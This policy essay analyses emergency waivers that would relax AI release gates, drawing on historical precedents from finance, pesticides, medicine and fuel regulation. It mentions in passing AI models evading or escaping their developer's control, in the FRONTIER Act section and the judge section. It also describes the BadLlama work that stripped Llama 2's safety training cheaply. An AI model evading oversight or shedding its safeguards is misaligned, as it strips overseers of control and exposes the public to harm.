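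The twelve-week condition alone ruled out a payment before late March. WHO's Director-General, who had discretion, had declared an emergency more than seven weeks earlier. The World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020) reports that the poorest countries had 4,653 confirmed cases when the conditions were met and 35,195 by April 24. These counts depended on testing, so the formula could miss a fast-growing outbreak in a country with few tests.

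Some of the strictness had a purpose, since investors would not have bought bonds that paid out for every local outbreak. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued for improving the fund instead of abandoning it, because appealing to donors after a crisis begins also causes delays. The Bank closed the fund in April 2021.

The British forecast and the pandemic bonds failed in opposite ways. A forecast can trigger action before damage occurs, but it will often do so when no serious damage was coming. A count of deaths or infections avoids most of those false alarms, but it rises only as people are harmed. The drafters of an AI release clause would face the same choice between acting on a warning of an attack and waiting until a set number of hospitals have failed.

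### How discretionary emergencies became routine

American pesticide law relies more on discretion. Section 18 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt a state or federal agency from the normal requirements when "emergency conditions exist". EPA rules describe such an emergency as urgent and non-routine. Growers usually ask their state's agriculture department to apply to the EPA. Since 2006, a state that expects its emergency to continue has often been able to reapply by certifying that the situation hasn't changed, instead of making the whole case again.

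The insecticide sulfoxaflor shows where this can lead. A federal appeals court cancelled its approval in 2015 because the EPA lacked adequate data on bees. When the EPA approved it again the following year, it left out cotton and sorghum, and states used emergency exemptions for those crops. In June 2019 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counted 11 states with new exemptions. Ten of them had received one for at least four consecutive years, and five for at least six. Growers had a real problem with a newly arrived sorghum aphid, but it is hard to call an emergency non-routine when a state can predict it six years in a row. The EPA approved ordinary use on both crops in July 2019.

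The same thing happened in the EU. Article 53 limits each emergency authorisation to 120 days, but a government can issue another the next season. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 authorisations of banned substances between 2019 and 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. But in 2021 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 of the neonicotinoid authorisations, covering sugar beet in 11 countries, and concluded that all were justified, because growers had no adequate alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives.

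On January 19, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case from Belgium that Article 53 does not allow emergency authorisations for neonicotinoid seed treatments that EU legislation has expressly banned. As in the US tariff case, the Court did not have to decide whether there was an emergency. The ruling did not bind British courts, and four days later the British minister approved Cruiser SB for 2023.

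Luke Pollard, an opposition MP, objected that the British government had made yearly approval of neonicotinoids its baseline, even if a threshold then applied (Parallel Parliament's *Neonicotinoids and other Pesticides* reproduces the debate). Applicants also became used to the exemption. According to The Wildlife Trusts, British Sugar asked in August 2020 for "no more than three years" to develop alternatives, but applied again for 2024.

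The number of requests also put pressure on the reviewers. The UK Expert Committee on Pesticides' *Annual Report 2021* (2022) recorded 33 emergency applications in one year and suggested that growers were losing products as companies withdrew them. The next year the government referred only "novel and contentious" cases, of which there were three. The committee declined to support any of them, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2023). The change in referrals gave members more time to assess new chemicals, but they no longer saw most emergency requests.

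The same pest can return each spring, so repeated approvals do not prove that the declarations were false. But a problem that returns every year should go through the ordinary approval process. If developers obtained an emergency waiver for every third frontier model, the most likely explanation would be that the normal tests were too slow, and legislators could then decide openly whether to shorten them.

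### Urgency that the claimant created

A criterion can be met and still deserve no weight, because the claimant created the conditions that meet it. US courts have dealt with this most often in cases about how agencies make regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments, but the agency can skip this for "good cause" if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

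Courts usually reject good cause when the agency caused the time pressure. In *Council of the Southern Mountains v. Donovan* (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington warned that an agency could otherwise wait until just before a deadline and then claim it had no time for comments. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2018), another appeals court ruled that an agency's own delay cannot be good cause. The highway agency had postponed an increase in fuel-economy fines several times, then cited the approaching date as a reason to suspend the increase without consultation.

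Of these cases, *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) is the closest to the situation of an AI developer with a launch date. In 2001, the EPA announced strict pollution limits for diesel engines built from 2010. Navistar, an engine maker, chose a technology that did not meet them and relied on emission credits it had earned earlier. When the credits were about to run out, the EPA issued an emergency regulation that let manufacturers pay a penalty and keep selling non-compliant engines. Navistar's competitors sued. The court agreed that the regulation's only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices" and struck it down.

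Time spent on preparation does not always count as delay. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted good cause for an emergency regulation requiring healthcare workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19, although officials had taken two months to write it. The justices did not consider two months excessive for a 73-page regulation. Whoever declares an emergency to relax an AI release gate would similarly need to distinguish a developer that started its tests late from one whose tests took a long time.

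Courts discussed self-created emergencies most fully in litigation over the US Navy's sonar exercises off southern California. The Navy planned 14 exercises between February 2007 and January 2009. Environmental groups led by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that the sonar would injure whales and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. The Navy did not plan to finish the statement until January 2009, when the exercises would be over. A federal district judge in Los Angeles ordered the Navy to reduce or shut off the sonar in certain conditions.

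In January 2008 the Navy asked for help from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees environmental reviews. The council has a regulation allowing "alternative arrangements" in emergency circumstances. It found that the court order created such circumstances, because the Navy might be unable to certify its ships as ready for war, and let the exercises continue under other safeguards.

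The judge rejected this in February. She held that the emergency was "a creature of its own making", because the Navy had failed to prepare adequate environmental documents in time. The appeals court agreed that the NRDC would probably win on this point. It reasoned that emergency circumstances are sudden or unforeseen. The Navy had known about the exercises for years, and it could have predicted the court order because it was losing the lawsuit.

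The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in November 2008, in *Winter v. NRDC*. It held that the lower courts had required too little proof that harm to the whales was likely, and that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the harm the groups had alleged. The Navy was therefore able to train without the two restrictions it had challenged. The Court did not decide whether the Council could treat the court order as an emergency, so the lower courts' reasoning on that question is a useful argument but not a binding precedent.

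A legislature that wants to exclude self-created urgency should do so expressly. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement is a good model. It allows a government to buy without a competition in cases of extreme urgency, but only if the buyer could not have foreseen the events that caused the urgency and the urgency is in no way attributable to the buyer. An AI law could apply the same test to the developer and any agency supporting the request, and require them to hand over their test schedule, staffing records and launch contracts. If refusing the request would mainly hurt third parties, such as patients, the law could still allow supervised supply to defenders but not a general release.

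### Four candidate criteria for AI

It matters who does the measuring. In 2026 British growers obtained emergency use of a different insecticide, according to the National Farmers' Union's *Industry secures emergency authorisation for aphid control*. On younger plants, they could spray once they found five wingless green aphids per 20 plants. This threshold depends on a count of aphids instead of a forecast, but the grower who wants to spray does the counting. Growers have to record their counts, so an inspector can at least look for implausible ones.

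A confirmed attack is probably the best criterion for an AI waiver. Victims, independent investigators and a government cybersecurity agency can verify it without asking the developer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. But it has more than a thousand entries, and criminals attack hospitals all the time. If any listed flaw counted, a developer could cite one whenever it wanted a waiver. The agency also looks for a clear remedy before listing a flaw, so it might leave out the flaws that engineers most need a new model to fix.

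A better clause would apply only to an attack that is still in progress, is disrupting an essential service, and uses a flaw that the model can demonstrably repair. It would also need to address attacks that an AI company caused. OpenAI, for example, should not be able to cite the Hugging Face attack as grounds for releasing another model early.

A rival's measured capability looks more precise than it is. Independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation, can test a rival's model only if they have access to it, which a foreign laboratory may refuse before release. Even with access, the result depends on the method. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. It had warned in May that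 its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a legal threshold fell between the lowest and highest values, whether the model met it would depend on which value was used.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, differ even more. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent with its standard harness, the software through which a model receives a task and acts on it. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. If a law relaxed the gate once a rival scored 80 percent, a developer that wanted the waiver would cite the higher of these two genuine results, and an opponent would cite the lower.

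A law could specify the harness and the evaluator, but it would soon need updating. The measurement would also leave open the most important question, which is whether a rival's model is about to cause harm that releasing a domestic model early would prevent. A high score shows only that the rival's model is capable. The missile-gap estimates had the same weakness.

Anyone can verify a rival's public release and usually date it to the hour. OpenAI's competitor clause uses such a release as one of its criteria. But companies release frontier models so often that the condition would hold almost continuously. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count a preview for ten customers, or a model released without its dangerous capabilities enabled. Two developers could take turns releasing models, each meeting the condition for the other. The criterion would be more defensible if it required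 published weights and a confirmed misuse of them, but then the misuse would be the main justification for relaxing the gate.

An official threat level is the easiest criterion to write into a law, since the declarant only has to look up the current level. But setting the level takes discretion, so the criterion mostly moves the discretion to another office. From 2002 to 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security published a colour-coded terrorism alert, which never fell below yellow, the middle of its five colours. Tom Ridge, the department's first secretary, wrote in 2009 that two cabinet colleagues urged him to raise the alert just before the 2004 election, and that he wondered whether their reasons were political. He did not raise it, and a White House adviser who took part in the discussion denied that politics played any role.

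In Britain, an intelligence centre sets the terrorism threat level independently of ministers. A threat level set this way would be a safer trigger for relaxing an AI release gate, provided that the centre published a separate level for cyberattacks and did not know which developers were waiting for a waiver. A high threat level would still be a weak reason to release any particular model.

### A criterion that is necessary but not sufficient

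None of these facts would justify a waiver by itself, but a confirmed attack would make a good minimum condition. The declarant could not relax the gate without one, and even with one would have to decide whether the model would help. Britain's approvals of Cruiser SB were similar, since growers needed both the minister's permission and a high enough forecast. In 2025 Hardy found that four of the five legal conditions were met but still refused permission.

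Requiring both an objective criterion and the declarant's approval reduces false declarations but causes more real emergencies to be missed. Suppose 30 percent of false alarms meet the criterion, and the declarant would approve 20 percent of all false alarms. If the errors are independent, 6 percent of false alarms pass both tests. But if 90 percent of real emergencies meet the criterion and the declarant would approve 80 percent, only 72 percent pass both. False declarations fall by less if the declarant relies on the same evidence as the criterion.

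The order of the decisions matters too. The British minister gave permission in January and the forecast came in March, so a high forecast let the treatment go ahead without anyone reassessing the harm to bees. That order suited a crop that growers have to sow in spring. An AI clause should require the criterion to be met before the declarant decides, so that the declarant can judge the model with the attack already under way and the latest test results available.

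The drafters could also apply the strict criterion only to general release. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, a declarant with discretion could still give the model to a few defenders under supervision. In Case A, the attack on the hospitals would meet the criterion, but the declarant might well find that giving the model to the engineers was enough. In Case B, the single-source report would not meet it, however alarming, so officials would have to find an actual attack or ask the legislature to change the law. In Case C, the developer might find a genuine attack to cite, and the declarant would then have to ask whether the developer's model could repair the flaw and why the developer had waited until its launch date to offer it.

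## Splitting the decision between bodies and limiting its duration

Even after a confirmed attack, a person or body that can declare an emergency alone could relax the AI release gate for a poor reason or keep it relaxed for too long. Requiring a second body's approval guards against the first problem. An expiry date guards against the second, because the relaxation ends unless someone renews it. Governments have tried both safeguards in several fields, with mixed results.

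### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic gave different people the power to recognise an emergency and the power to deal with it. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino describe the arrangement in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), an article comparing emergency powers. When the Senate decided that Rome was in danger, it asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. A consul named someone other than himself, and that person held almost unchecked power for up to six months.

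The consuls lost power by agreeing to name a dictator, since the dictator outranked them. The historian Livy reports that in 431 BC both consuls refused the Senate's request to name one, and gave way only when the tribunes, who represented the common people, threatened to imprison them. Livy wrote about four centuries later, so the story may not be accurate.

The six-month limit on Roman dictators was probably looser than many later writers believed. Van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* cites the legal historian Marc de Wilde, who found that six of the 94 recorded dictators served well beyond six months. No surviving source mentions a dispute about it. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Lazar counted seven dictators who changed the structure of government by legislation. Van den Berge argues that a shared religious, moral and legal idea of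 good faith probably restrained dictators more than formal rules did. He criticises Bruce Ackerman, who proposed requiring a larger majority each time an emergency is renewed, for trusting the formal limits too much.

The separation of roles failed when the future dictator controlled the people who appointed him. Sulla in 82 BC and Julius Caesar in 49 BC both commanded armies, so the magistrates who arranged their appointments could not realistically refuse. A president who can dismiss the official whose approval is also required has a milder form of the same advantage.

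For a release gate, the Roman arrangement suggests that whoever declares the emergency should neither supply the model nor receive it. A cybersecurity agency could confirm that the attack is real, and another body could decide which models may help. Drafters can copy that division, but they cannot count on the good faith that seems to have supported it in Rome.

### Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve

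Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the US central bank lend to businesses other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 the Federal Reserve used it to rescue individual firms, including the insurer AIG, and did not legally need anyone else's consent. Congress changed the rule in 2010. An emergency programme now has to meet several conditions:

1. At least five members of the Federal Reserve's board normally vote for it.
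2. The Treasury Secretary approves it before it begins.
3. It is open to a broad group of borrowers and does not exist to rescue one failing company.
4. The Federal Reserve reports to two congressional committees within seven days, and every 30 days after that.

If a case is urgent and some members cannot be reached, as few as two can act, provided that every available member agrees.

The Treasury approved several programmes in the spring of 2020, as Covid-19 disrupted markets. In November, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend five of them beyond December 31. The Federal Reserve said publicly that it would have preferred to keep all the programmes. Mnuchin argued that the five had served their purpose and that Congress had meant them to end, while Democrats accused him of limiting the incoming Biden administration's options.

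So the second approver has refused at least once, but at renewal, when markets were calm, and not in the first days of the crisis. Mnuchin had occasion to refuse because of the expiry date.

The third condition could also be useful in an AI clause. If a waiver had to be open to any model that met the same test, an official would find it harder to write one for a favoured company. Sometimes, though, only one model will be good enough, and the waiver would then cover only that model in practice.

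### Two failed banks in March 2023

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally use the method that costs its insurance fund least. Depositors with more than $250,000 may then lose money. The "systemic risk exception" lets the FDIC protect them when their losses could endanger the wider economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) explains that the Treasury Secretary decides whether to use the exception, in consultation with the President and on a written recommendation from the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. Two thirds of each agency's board must support the recommendation.

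Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and Signature Bank failed that Sunday. The two banks had an estimated $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, approved it on Sunday evening. All three bodies had agreed within hours of Signature's failure and a little over two days after Silicon Valley Bank's. Several bodies can therefore approve an emergency decision quickly, at least when the law has named them in advance and they have expert staff to call in at a weekend.

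The approving bodies were less separate than they look. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had worked together to gather information from market participants. Each had also supervised one of the banks. GAO's *Bank Regulation* criticised that supervision because the regulators had not added the earlier warning triggers that GAO had in 2011 recommended they consider, and because one of the banks received no substantial downgrade until the day before it failed. Protecting the depositors limited the damage from the regulators' own mistakes, but refusing to protect them would mainly have hurt depositors and other banks.

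The law requires a GAO review each time the exception is used. GAO (2023) completed the first audit between March and April, and the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023) observed that it largely described the facts and the agencies' own rationale. In a fuller audit in January 2025, GAO concluded that the decision had likely helped prevent more financial instability. Conditions had worsened sharply after the failures, and most had appeared to stabilise by the end of March 2023, but nobody can know how they would have developed without the guarantee. The fuller audit took almost two years, so it came too late to correct this decision, though it could improve the next one.

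Two of the exception's other rules would suit an AI waiver. The FDIC recovers its losses through a levy on banks, and it may consider who benefited when it sets the levy. In this case it charged 114 banks that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits. An AI law could take back the profit that a developer makes from an early release, which would bring the developer in the threshold model back to society's 20 percent. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* also lists a requirement that the failed bank's regulator report to Congress on its own supervision. An AI law could likewise require a developer that asks for a waiver to explain why its tests are unfinished.

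No Treasury Secretary is publicly known to have rejected a joint recommendation to use the exception. But a body whose consent is required can also bargain over the terms, and counting refusals would miss that influence. In October 2008, Treasury and Federal Reserve officials wanted the FDIC to guarantee the debts of the whole banking system. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC, recounts in *Bull by the Horns* (2012) that she refused and agreed only to a narrower guarantee of new debt, with banks paying a fee for it.

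### Emergency authorisation of medical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a vaccine, drug, test or device in an emergency before it has completed the ordinary approval process. This resembles an AI release gate more closely than bank rescues do, because the regulator lets people use a product whose testing is incomplete. The law divides the decision into three steps:

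1. A cabinet secretary identifies a threat. The Homeland Security Secretary can do so for a possible attack on the country, the Defense Secretary for a threat to the armed forces, and the Health Secretary for a danger to public health.
2. The Health Secretary declares that the threat justifies emergency authorisations.
3. The FDA examines each product. It must reasonably believe that the product may work, and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. There must also be no adequate approved alternative available.

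The first authorisation, in 2005, shows how dividing the decision can prevent a department that wants a product from setting the terms of its use. A federal judge had stopped the Pentagon from vaccinating troops against anthrax without their consent, because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for that use. In December 2004 the Deputy Defense Secretary found a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax. The Health Secretary made the declaration in January, and the FDA authorised the vaccine later that month, but only if troops could refuse it.

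During the Covid-19 pandemic, the same person took the first two steps. In February 2020 Health Secretary Alex Azar found that there was a public health emergency and then declared that it justified authorising tests. Requiring both steps could not restrain him, since he was unlikely to disagree with his own finding.

More of the refusals have come from the FDA's decisions on individual products. In 2022 it declined to authorise the antidepressant fluvoxamine as a Covid-19 treatment because it found the evidence of benefit insufficient. It also authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in March 2020 but revoked the authorisation in June, after further evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work. An AI clause could likewise treat the attack and the model as separate questions, so that proof of an attack would not count as proof that the model is safe or useful.

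| Field | Who starts the process | Whose agreement is needed | Publicly known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Senate | A consul | In 431 BC, according to Livy, until the tribunes intervened |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | Federal Reserve board | Treasury Secretary | Refusal to extend five programmes in 2020 |
| Systemic risk exception | FDIC and Federal Reserve boards | Treasury Secretary | None by a Secretary; the FDIC narrowed a proposal in 2008 |
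| Emergency medical products | A cabinet secretary | Health Secretary, then the FDA for each product | None known by the Health Secretary; several by the FDA |

Requiring a second body to approve the emergency declaration may be useful even if few refusals are on record. Officials who expect a refusal may never ask, and a refusal in a private meeting leaves no public record.

### What a second key adds

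The threshold model shows when a second key can change the outcome. Suppose two bodies with thresholds t₁ and t₂ read the same evidence and both must agree. They will declare an emergency only when:

p > the higher of t₁ and t₂

If society wants an emergency declared once the probability that it is real reaches 20 percent, an administration that would act at 8 percent is too quick to declare one. Requiring the agreement of an independent board that would act at 20 percent raises the joint threshold to 20 percent. If the second body is instead an official who waits for 40 percent, the pair will miss every real emergency with a probability between 20 and 40 percent. If it is a developer that would act at 5 percent, its agreement adds nothing, because it will approve whatever the administration does. Requiring a second body to agree therefore helps only if that body is more cautious than the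 first, and it can never correct a first body that is already too cautious.

Neither threshold helps if the evidence is wrong. If the claimant's file makes a 10 percent probability look like 30 percent, the administration and the board will both approve. The very cautious official would refuse without noticing the mistake, and would also refuse if 30 percent were correct.

The second body needs its own evidence. If the claimant's file persuades the declarant in 30 out of 100 false alarms, a second body that reads only that file and applies the same threshold would approve all 30. If the second body also tests the model or consults another agency, and this exposes two thirds of the misleading files, it would approve only ten. In Case B, the only evidence is one secret report about a rival's model, so a second signature would add little protection unless the signatory could draw on another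 source.

Independent checking takes time, and an attack does more damage the longer it lasts. In Case A, it would therefore be better to let the engineers start at once and require the second body's agreement within a day. If that body refused or did not answer in time, the access would end.

### Fuel waivers that lasted all summer

Since 2005 the US Clean Air Act has let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with the Energy Secretary's agreement, waive pollution rules for petrol when a region faces "extreme and unusual" supply problems. The problems must result from a natural disaster, an equipment failure or another event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented, and not from suppliers' lack of prudent planning. The waiver must cover the smallest area necessary and can last no more than 20 days.

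The limit works as intended when the disruption is short. In May 2021 a cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The EPA waived its petrol rules in the affected states, and the waivers ended that month after the pipeline restarted.

The same law has worked differently for E15, petrol containing up to 15 percent ethanol. Federal rules restrict its sale in much of the country in summer because the blend evaporates easily and adds to smog. The EPA tried to allow year-round sales by regulation in 2019, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the agency lacked the power to do so. In the spring of 2022 the EPA used the emergency waiver instead, citing the effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on fuel supplies. It renewed the waiver until the summer season ended on September 15, and did the same in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Covering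 May 1 to September 15 takes seven consecutive waivers.

The war did affect fuel markets, and more ethanol meant more fuel. But by the third summer, Congress and the EPA could have planned for the shortage. The law excludes shortages caused by suppliers' poor planning but does not mention poor planning by governments. It also requires that the original event was unforeseeable, but not that its continuation was.

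The 20-day limit did not stop the EPA from renewing the E15 waivers, but it made officials publish a new decision every few weeks. The EPA usually announced at the start of the season that it expected to keep renewing them. Requiring the Energy Secretary's agreement added little, since the Secretary and the EPA Administrator both answered to a President who had endorsed the policy. The EPA also kept using a power meant for short disruptions after a court had ruled out the ordinary route.

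For an AI gate, the number of renewals matters at least as much as the length of each one. An official in Case B could renew a waiver every 20 days for as long as a rival country kept building models. A limit on total days, after which only the legislature could extend the waiver, would prevent this. The exclusion for poor planning would bar a developer in Case C that had started its tests late.

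### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed emergency procedure yet drafted for American AI law would tighten a release gate, not relax it. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House that July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

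The process could begin with an independent verification organisation, a licensed body that the largest developers would have to hire to assess their safety measures. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could ignore a referral or act without one. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier, so a smaller laboratory might not have one.

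After that, the bill sets a series of deadlines:

- **Provisional order:** the Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
- **Hearing:** the developer can request one within ten days. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order, and bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it.
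- **Final order:** this requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
- **Reports:** relevant congressional committees receive each order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year.

The Secretary must also lift an order once its stated conditions are met or the risk has passed. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* emphasises that Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applies this limit even to the President. Officials could no longer use export controls for this purpose, as the administration arguably did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

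The safeguards have gaps. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The Secretary or a designee conducts the hearing. Final orders can be renewed without limit if there is a new finding each time. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it, and the 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted less than half that long.

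### A judge as the second key

Anthropic has proposed a stricter procedure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of a private early draft, reports that the Commerce Department could halt a model only with an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and that other federal agencies could not suspend it. The draft's harm thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

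Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models on 90 minutes' notice, would gain from this requirement, but that does not make it a bad idea. Federal judges keep their posts for life, so a president could not dismiss one who refused, but he could dismiss members of most independent boards after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Courts can also issue temporary orders within a day. However, a judge knows little about frontier models and would have to rely on what the parties present. A model that had escaped its developer's control could also do a lot of damage during the hearing.

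When a judge is asked to relax the gate in an emergency, there might be no one arguing against it, because the developer and the government could both want the release. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents has worked in a similar way. It refused only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its judges did ask for changes, and over three months in 2013 about a quarter of applications changed substantially before approval. Congress still decided in 2015 that the court should be able to hear from outside experts in important cases. A judge deciding on an AI waiver would similarly need someone whose job was to argue for keeping the gate.

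### Turning the safeguards round

A drafter could adapt Section 8 to an emergency that relaxes a release gate, but copying its deadlines would be a mistake. A 45-day relaxation would last longer than both the 21 days of government access in Senator Warner's bill and the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, so even a provisional waiver could eliminate either check.

| Safeguard | In the FRONTIER Act, to stop a model | In a relaxing emergency, to release one |
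|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Why the model is an imminent danger | What the attack is, how the model would help, which tests are missing and why supervised access is not enough |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary | On the developer and any official who supports the release |
| First time limit | 45 days | A few days, for supervised access only |
| Renewal | New finding every 90 days, without limit | New finding and further test results each time, with a limit on total days |
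| Court review | After a final order | Before general release, with someone to argue against it |
| Notice to Congress | Within three days | Before general release, or within hours for supervised access |
| Verifiers | Refer dangers within 72 hours | Report known dangers before the decision |

The burden of proof is meant to protect whoever would suffer from a mistaken order, so it shifts when that party changes. Under Section 8 that party is mainly the developer, but under a waiver it is the public, which cannot present its own evidence about a model it has never seen. The party that wants the release should therefore have to show that it is justified, and the gate should stay in place if the evidence is evenly balanced.

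Verifiers would be useful in both directions because they would already know the model when an emergency began, but the developer would be their client. The bill would require them to show independence from the AI industry, and their licences could be revoked if they lost it. Even so, a verifier that hoped to keep a large client might hesitate to block a profitable release, so its report would be better used as evidence for the second body than as the second approval.

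### Once the weights are public

All these time limits depend on someone being able to end the release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off users when a waiver expires, but copies of published weights will keep working after that date.

In the threshold model, suppose that public access through the developer's servers adds an expected harm of 0.5 per day. Ending access after ten days limits the total expected harm, H, to 5. If the release could avert a loss of 100, the threshold is then 5 percent. After 40 days, H reaches 20 and the threshold is 20 percent. Publishing the weights might cause an expected harm of 20 whether the waiver lasts one day or a year, so shortening the waiver would not lower the threshold.

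The FRONTIER Act could not solve this problem either. An emergency order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights before the order, or, in practice, anyone beyond the reach of American courts.

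Once a model's weights are published, people may be able to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Restricting who receives the weights does not always prevent a leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. If the engineers in Case A received the model, they should therefore use it on the developer's computers where possible.

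Even access through a developer's servers is only partly reversible. Cutting it off will not erase what an attacker has learned about a flaw, or recall another model that somebody has trained on the model's answers. Supervision reduces these risks by limiting who can ask questions and recording what they ask.

Publishing the model has some advantages in an emergency. Some hospitals may be unable to send confidential data to an outside company, and a network under attack may have lost its connection. Defenders who hold their own copy also do not depend on a company or government that might withdraw access, as happened to users of Mythos 5 in June 2026. But a developer could meet most of these needs by installing the model on a few secured machines and retrieving them when the waiver expires. That would be slower and more expensive than publishing, and a copy might still leak, but the developer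 would be able to end access on the expiry date, which is not possible once a model is published.
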